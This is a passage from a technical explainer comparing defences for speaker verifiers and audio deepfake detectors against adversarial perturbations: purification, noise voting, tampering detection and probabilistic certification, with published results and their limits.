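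Another diffusion purifier, DAP, supports the same conclusion. It runs the removal stage on the attacked recording without first adding noise. Its clean EER was 1.65%, lower than AudioPure's, but its EER under three white-box attacks averaged between 13% and 19%, compared with about 3.5% for AudioPure. Of the two, only DAP had trained on attacked recordings.

The researchers then replaced part of the random noise with noise that a network computes for each recording. They trained this network, the Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor (PnP), with the verifier frozen, by minimising

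$$\max\big(0,\,m-s(x,\hat x)\big)+\max\big(0,\,m-s(x,\hat x_{\text{adv}})\big)+\gamma\,E$$

Here $s$ is the verifier's similarity score, $\hat x$ and $\hat x_{\text{adv}}$ are the purified versions of a clean recording and its attacked copy, and $m$ is a target similarity of 0.9. $E$ is the noise energy, which a small weight $\gamma$ limits. Both purified versions should still match the original speaker.

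PnP resembles adversarial training, but it trains a network in front of the verifier instead of the verifier itself. It also uses fixed training attacks, which the researchers computed against the ECAPA-TDNN verifier alone and did not update as PnP learned.

PnP had a clean EER of 1.75% and took 0.014 seconds to process each second of audio, compared with 2.90% and 0.050 seconds for AudioPure on the same hardware. With two noise steps, PnP cut the success rate of the *Who is Real Bob?* query attack from 76.60% to 2.40%. AudioPure cut it to 2.87%, so PnP's main advantages here are its speed and lower clean error. The researchers also describe PnP as competitive against an attacker who has the purifier's parameters.

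### Why random noise can undo a computed perturbation

Adding random noise would not have helped the four-sample toy detector described earlier. That detector is a weighted sum, so the perturbation changes the score by the same amount whatever else is in the recording. The perturbed spoof scored 0.01, just enough to pass. Random noise scatters the score around 0.01, and the average over many noisy copies is still 0.01.

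A real network bends, and a perturbation may work only in a small region around one exact recording. If the perturbation raises an impostor's score by 3 points at that spot but by 0.2 points on average across the surrounding region, noise that spreads over the region removes most of the gain. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Voting for the right answer*, call such regions blind spots. Their defence scores the recording and $K$ noisy copies and averages the results:

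$$s_{\text{vote}}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}s(x+\eta_k),\qquad \eta_0=0$$

They tested it with 50 copies on a residual-network verifier. They set the threshold on 27,720 VoxCeleb1 trials and attacked 10,000 others with five-step BIM. Their noise levels and attack budgets appear to be in 16-bit sample values, so 60 is about 0.0018 of full scale and 5 is about 0.00015. The table gives error rates in per cent.

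| Noise level | Impostors accepted, clean | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | Targets rejected, clean | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | 71.83 | 89.38 | 2.56 | 74.92 | 91.94 |
| 30 | 2.16 | 10.62 | 29.66 | 3.32 | 16.78 | 42.52 |
| 60 | 2.14 | 4.63 | 9.43 | 4.95 | 10.74 | 21.77 |
| 120 | 1.61 | 2.54 | 3.60 | 8.12 | 12.18 | 16.67 |

More noise protects better against impostors but rejects more genuine customers, because it makes speakers match their own enrolment recordings less closely. A noise level of 1 gave almost no protection. The noise has to be several times larger than the perturbation, and the perturbations tested here were small. The best-protected settings used noise at least 12 times the perturbation budget. If that ratio held, the budget of 0.002 common in adversarial training would need noise of about 0.024, more than ten times the level of 60 in the table.

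Ten copies gave most of the benefit of 50. To test an attacker who knows the defence, Wu and colleagues used five copies, because each extra copy makes the attack take more computation. False acceptances rose only from 10.66% to 13.29%, and running the attack for more than ten steps added little. They attribute this to the defence's randomness, which keeps the attacker from computing the exact gradient. But this is a form of gradient masking, and the modest rise is weak evidence of robustness because an attacker can get around the masking by averaging the gradient over many random draws at every step.

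### Noise costs a spoofing detector more

A speaker's voice remains recognisable to a verifier under some noise, but a spoofing detector often relies on faint traces of synthesis, which noise can mask along with the adversarial perturbation. In *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kayhan and Yan (2026) compared ten defences on three detectors: AASIST, RawGAT-ST (an earlier graph-attention network) and Res-TSSDNet (a residual network that works on the waveform). Each test used 600 bona fide recordings and 600 spoofs from ASVspoof 2019 logical access.

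The table shows some of the results as percentages. The attacked EER is the average over three attacks, which are PGD with a per-sample limit of 0.005, PGD with a limit on total energy, and Carlini-Wagner.

| Defence | AASIST, clean | Attacked | RawGAT-ST, clean | Attacked | Res-TSSDNet, clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 52.6 | 1.25 | 22.7 | 2.17 | 48.7 |
| Added noise | 9.83 | 26.9 | 1.67 | 22.6 | 24.42 | 30.0 |
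| Average over noisy copies | 14.42 | 20.9 | 1.83 | 22.3 | 21.58 | 27.4 |
| Coarse rounding of samples | 4.08 | 5.5 | 2.17 | 14.6 | 8.33 | 28.1 |
| Diffusion, same for all | 4.11 | 8.4 | 3.17 | 8.1 | 4.50 | 25.2 |
| Adaptive diffusion | 1.83 | 3.8 | 1.67 | 3.5 | 2.83 | 18.8 |

Adding noise raised two detectors' EER on clean audio to between 10% and 24%. It did little harm to RawGAT-ST on clean audio, but on average it didn't help under attack. Under the Carlini-Wagner attack, RawGAT-ST's EER was 37.92% with noise and 20.70% without. That attack searches for the smallest perturbation that fools the detector, so there was little for the noise to remove.

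The adaptive method in the last row purifies only suspicious recordings. It first purifies each recording lightly and compares the detector's scores before and after:

$$d(x)=s(x)-s(\hat x)$$

Purification might lower an attacked spoof's score from 3 to −1, a gap of 4, while changing an ordinary recording's score by 0.2. If the gap is more than a set number of standard deviations above its average on clean recordings, the system purifies the original recording again, much more strongly, and scores the result. Otherwise, it keeps the detector's first score. Kayhan and Yan fine-tuned the diffusion model on both bona fide and spoofed speech because a purifier trained only on human speech might alter a fake enough for the detector to accept it as real.

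The gate flagged at least 90% of attacked spoofs. It also flagged 2% to 5% of clean recordings for AASIST and RawGAT-ST, and 24% for Res-TSSDNet, the model for which the defence worked least well. On development data, applying the strong setting to every recording raised both the clean and the attacked EER for AASIST and RawGAT-ST, so that setting is usable only with the gate.

The gate is also the weak point, because an attacker who knows about it can craft a perturbation that both fools the detector and keeps the gap just below the gate's threshold. In Kayhan and Yan's adaptive test, the gate flagged only about a third of attacked spoofs. The EER was 13.33% for RawGAT-ST and 25.00% for AASIST, which is worse than the 16.67% that coarse rounding achieved. Since the attack alters only spoofs, the inequality in the previous section implies that at least a quarter of them would have passed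 AASIST at its usual threshold.

Even these figures are probably optimistic. Computing gradients through the diffusion model takes a lot of computation, so when the attack computed gradients, it treated purification as leaving the audio unchanged. It ran for only 20 steps and averaged eight random draws at each, and Kayhan and Yan concede that a longer attack might do more damage. The test used 120 spoofs, so the difference between adaptive and ordinary diffusion on RawGAT-ST, 13.33% against 14.17%, is a single recording.

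The method is also slow. On one graphics card, an ordinary recording took an average of 8 to 15 seconds to process, depending on the detector, and an attacked one took 31 to 52 seconds. PnP would add less than a tenth of a second of processing time for a four-second recording, but it protects a verifier, and nobody has shown that its learned noise would preserve the traces that a spoofing detector needs.

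### Detecting the tampering

Neither the verifier nor the spoofing detector learns to flag tampered human speech such as Ben's call. In *Investigating Robustness of Adversarial Samples Detection for Automatic Speaker Verification*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a third network to do so. It has four convolutional layers and uses a recording's MFCCs to classify it as clean or attacked. They trained it on VoxCeleb1 recordings from 30 speakers and tested it on ten others, with about equal numbers of clean and attacked recordings.

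The detector was more than 99% accurate when the test attack matched the training attack, and it also worked fairly well on attacks computed on a different verifier. The worst result came from training on attacks against an i-vector system and testing on attacks against an r-vector system. Accuracy fell to 72.45%, but the EER was only 6.27%, up from 0% on the kind of attack used in training, so resetting the threshold would have recovered most of the lost accuracy.

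The detector trained on BIM, which changes every value slightly, failed against the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes one value at a time. Its EER rose from 0.18% to 50.55%, which is no better than guessing. A detector trained on JSMA and tested on BIM had an EER of 10.15%, and one trained on both attacks stayed below 1% on each. Li and colleagues therefore recommend training on as many attack methods as possible.

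Detectors trained on small perturbations caught larger ones, but a detector trained on BIM at a budget of 1 was 48.65% accurate at a budget of 0.3. Accuracies of almost exactly 48.6% recur in the failed tests, probably because about that share of the test recordings were clean and the detector labelled everything clean.

Wu and colleagues' reconstruction defence can also detect attacks without training on attacked recordings. An attacked recording's score changes more as the recording passes through successive copies of the network, so they flagged recordings whose ten scores varied too much. For BIM, the detection EER was about 21% with the r-vector verifier and 17% with the x-vector verifier. The method generalises across attacks but is much less accurate than a trained detector facing an attack it was trained on. With the r-vector verifier, the method cut false acceptances on a mix of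 clean and attacked trials from 39% to 10%, but raised the rejection of genuine customers from 9% to 24%.

Neither study tested an attacker who tried to evade the detector. A tampering detector is another differentiable model in a chain, so the joint losses described earlier apply to it as they do to a spoofing detector.

### What a bound guarantees

Averaging over noisy copies can do more than blunt an attack. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that if a classifier gives one of two answers on a share $p$ of noisy copies, with $p$ above one half and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, then no perturbation with

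$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2<\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the majority answer. Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the square root of the perturbation's total energy and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The theorem covers every perturbation of that size, including ones that nobody has thought of. It applies to a spoofing detector's verdict, and to a verifier's decision on one claimed speaker.

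For audio, however, the guarantee covers only small changes. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, the defender can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.993, and the limit is about 2.46σ. With σ at 0.01, that covers a change of just under 0.0001 to each of 64,000 samples, a twentieth of the 0.002 budget. Covering the full budget would take noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2, a fifth of full scale, which would drown out most speech.

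A similar argument covers speaker embeddings. If the verifier averages unit-length embeddings over the noise and calls the result $\bar e$, then

$$\lVert\bar e(x+\delta)-\bar e(x)\rVert\le\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}$$

This bound applies to the score against any enrolled speaker, including customers who enrol later. But with σ at 0.01, the score is guaranteed to move by at most 0.1 only for changes of up to about 0.000005 per sample over the same 64,000 samples, which is a sixth of the smallest step in 16-bit audio.

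Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, bound something else. Their method, PV-VASM, takes one recording and one kind of change, such as a volume adjustment drawn at random between −10 and +10 decibels. It then estimates an upper limit on the probability that the change flips the detector's decision. Let $Z$ be the probability that the detector assigns to the correct class, so that the decision is wrong when $Z$ is below one half. For any negative $t$,

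$$P\big(Z<\tfrac12\big)\le e^{-t/2}\;\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big]$$

The researchers estimate the right-hand side from $k$ batches of $n$ random changes, take the largest batch average, and divide it by 0.9 for safety. The probability that the result is still too low is at most

$$\left(\frac{1}{1+0.01\,n/c^2}\right)^{k}$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of $e^{tZ}$ divided by its mean. With 20 batches of 1,000, this is about 3 in 10 million if $c$ is 3, but about 1 in 800 if $c$ is 5.

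Kushnir and colleagues applied PV-VASM to a detector with a wav2vec 2.0 front end and an AASIST classifier, using 300 recordings from the ASVspoof 5 evaluation set. The table gives the share of recordings for which PV-VASM certified a flip probability below 0.1%. Each certificate has a nominal one-in-a-million chance of being wrong.

| Random change | Recordings certified (%) |
|---|---|
| Volume, −10 to +10 dB | 98.7 |
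| Removing frequencies above 2.5 to 3 kHz | 98.3 |
| Speed, 0.75 to 1.35 times | 82.3 |
| Pitch, up to 6 semitones either way | 61.3 |
| Volume, filter and random noise together | 59.0 |
| Background noise, SNR 15 to 30 dB | 35.3 |
| Room echo | 8.3 |

A low share doesn't prove the detector is fragile. For background noise and room echo, the method's error limit averaged about 0.2, far above one in a million, so the sample was often too small to certify anything. Kushnir and colleagues say it can be hard to tell a loose bound from a weak detector.

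The smallest limits also need caution because PV-VASM estimates $c$ from the same random changes, with an approximation that can miss rare events. If a change flips the decision once in 50,000 draws, a sample of 20,000 contains no flip about two times in three, and the estimate of $c$ is then misleadingly small. The reported certificates below 0.001% therefore depend on an assumption about the rarest cases. A flip rate of 0.1%, by contrast, would almost certainly show up in 20,000 draws.

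PV-VASM can also give an upper bound on the share of a speech generator's output that passes as bona fide. Across six text-to-speech systems, the bounds ranged from 13.5% to 52.4%, and from 5.8% to 26.6% after fine-tuning on a tenth of each system's samples. For the commercial system ElevenLabs, the bound after fine-tuning was 20.0%, but with only 3,000 samples, the chance that it is too low is about 0.4%, much higher than one in a million.

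All of these certificates concern changes or sentences drawn at random from a stated range, so they give no protection against an attacker who chooses them deliberately. If the flip probability is 0.1%, an attacker who can test clips on a copy of the detector has a 63% chance of finding one that works within 1,000 random tries, and a gradient search would be much faster. PV-VASM is useful for checking how a detector will handle codecs, noise and new synthesisers before a bank buys it, but it doesn't bound the worst case that adversarial training targets.

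### Four points of comparison

The table lists the defences alongside Kawa and colleagues' LCNN, one of the few adversarially trained spoofing detectors with published EERs. The models, data and attacks differ between rows, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Defence | Retraining | Cost per recording | Clean error (%) | Attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, LCNN detector | The model itself | None | EER 2.27 → 8.82 | EER 12.47%, against 78.70% undefended |
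| Reconstruction, r-vector verifier | None, or light fine-tuning | Nine small networks | EER 8.87 → 14.59 | About 32% of impostors accepted, attack through one of nine copies |
| Noise and voting, noise level 60 | None | About 10 to 50 extra passes | Targets rejected 2.56 → 4.95 | 13.29% of impostors accepted, five copies |
| PnP, ECAPA-TDNN verifier | A new purifier | 0.014 s per second of audio | EER 1.25 → 1.75 | Described as competitive |
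| Adaptive diffusion, AASIST detector | A new purifier | 8 s clean, 45 s attacked | EER 1.17 → 1.83 | EER 25.00%, against 64.17% undefended |
| Separate tampering detector | A new detector | One small network | Depends on its threshold | Not tested |
| PV-VASM | None | Thousands of passes, before use | No change | Not covered |

On clean error, the newest purifiers look better than adversarial training. The difference in the last column is harder to judge. PGD on an adversarially trained model sends the gradient through the whole defence, because the defence consists of the model's own parameters. A purifier, gate or random draw adds a component that the attack must also account for, and a test that omits it or approximates it crudely will overstate the defence's robustness. AASIST's EER with adaptive diffusion was 4.25% when the attacker ignored the defence and 25.00% when the attacker took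 it into account. Joshi and colleagues found that preprocessing kept more accuracy than adversarial training, but this result also needs to be checked against attacks that take the preprocessing into account.

A developer can also combine the two approaches, as Chen and colleagues did with their clustering method. A bank could put PnP in front of a hardened verifier, though the noise would have to suit a model that already tolerates small changes.

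Kayhan and Yan compared their method with nine others, none of which was an adversarially trained detector. They argue that retraining makes a defence specific to the attacks seen in training and is impractical for a fixed detector. A direct comparison would involve adversarially training one copy of AASIST, putting a purifier in front of another, and attacking both systems end to end with the same number of steps and restarts.
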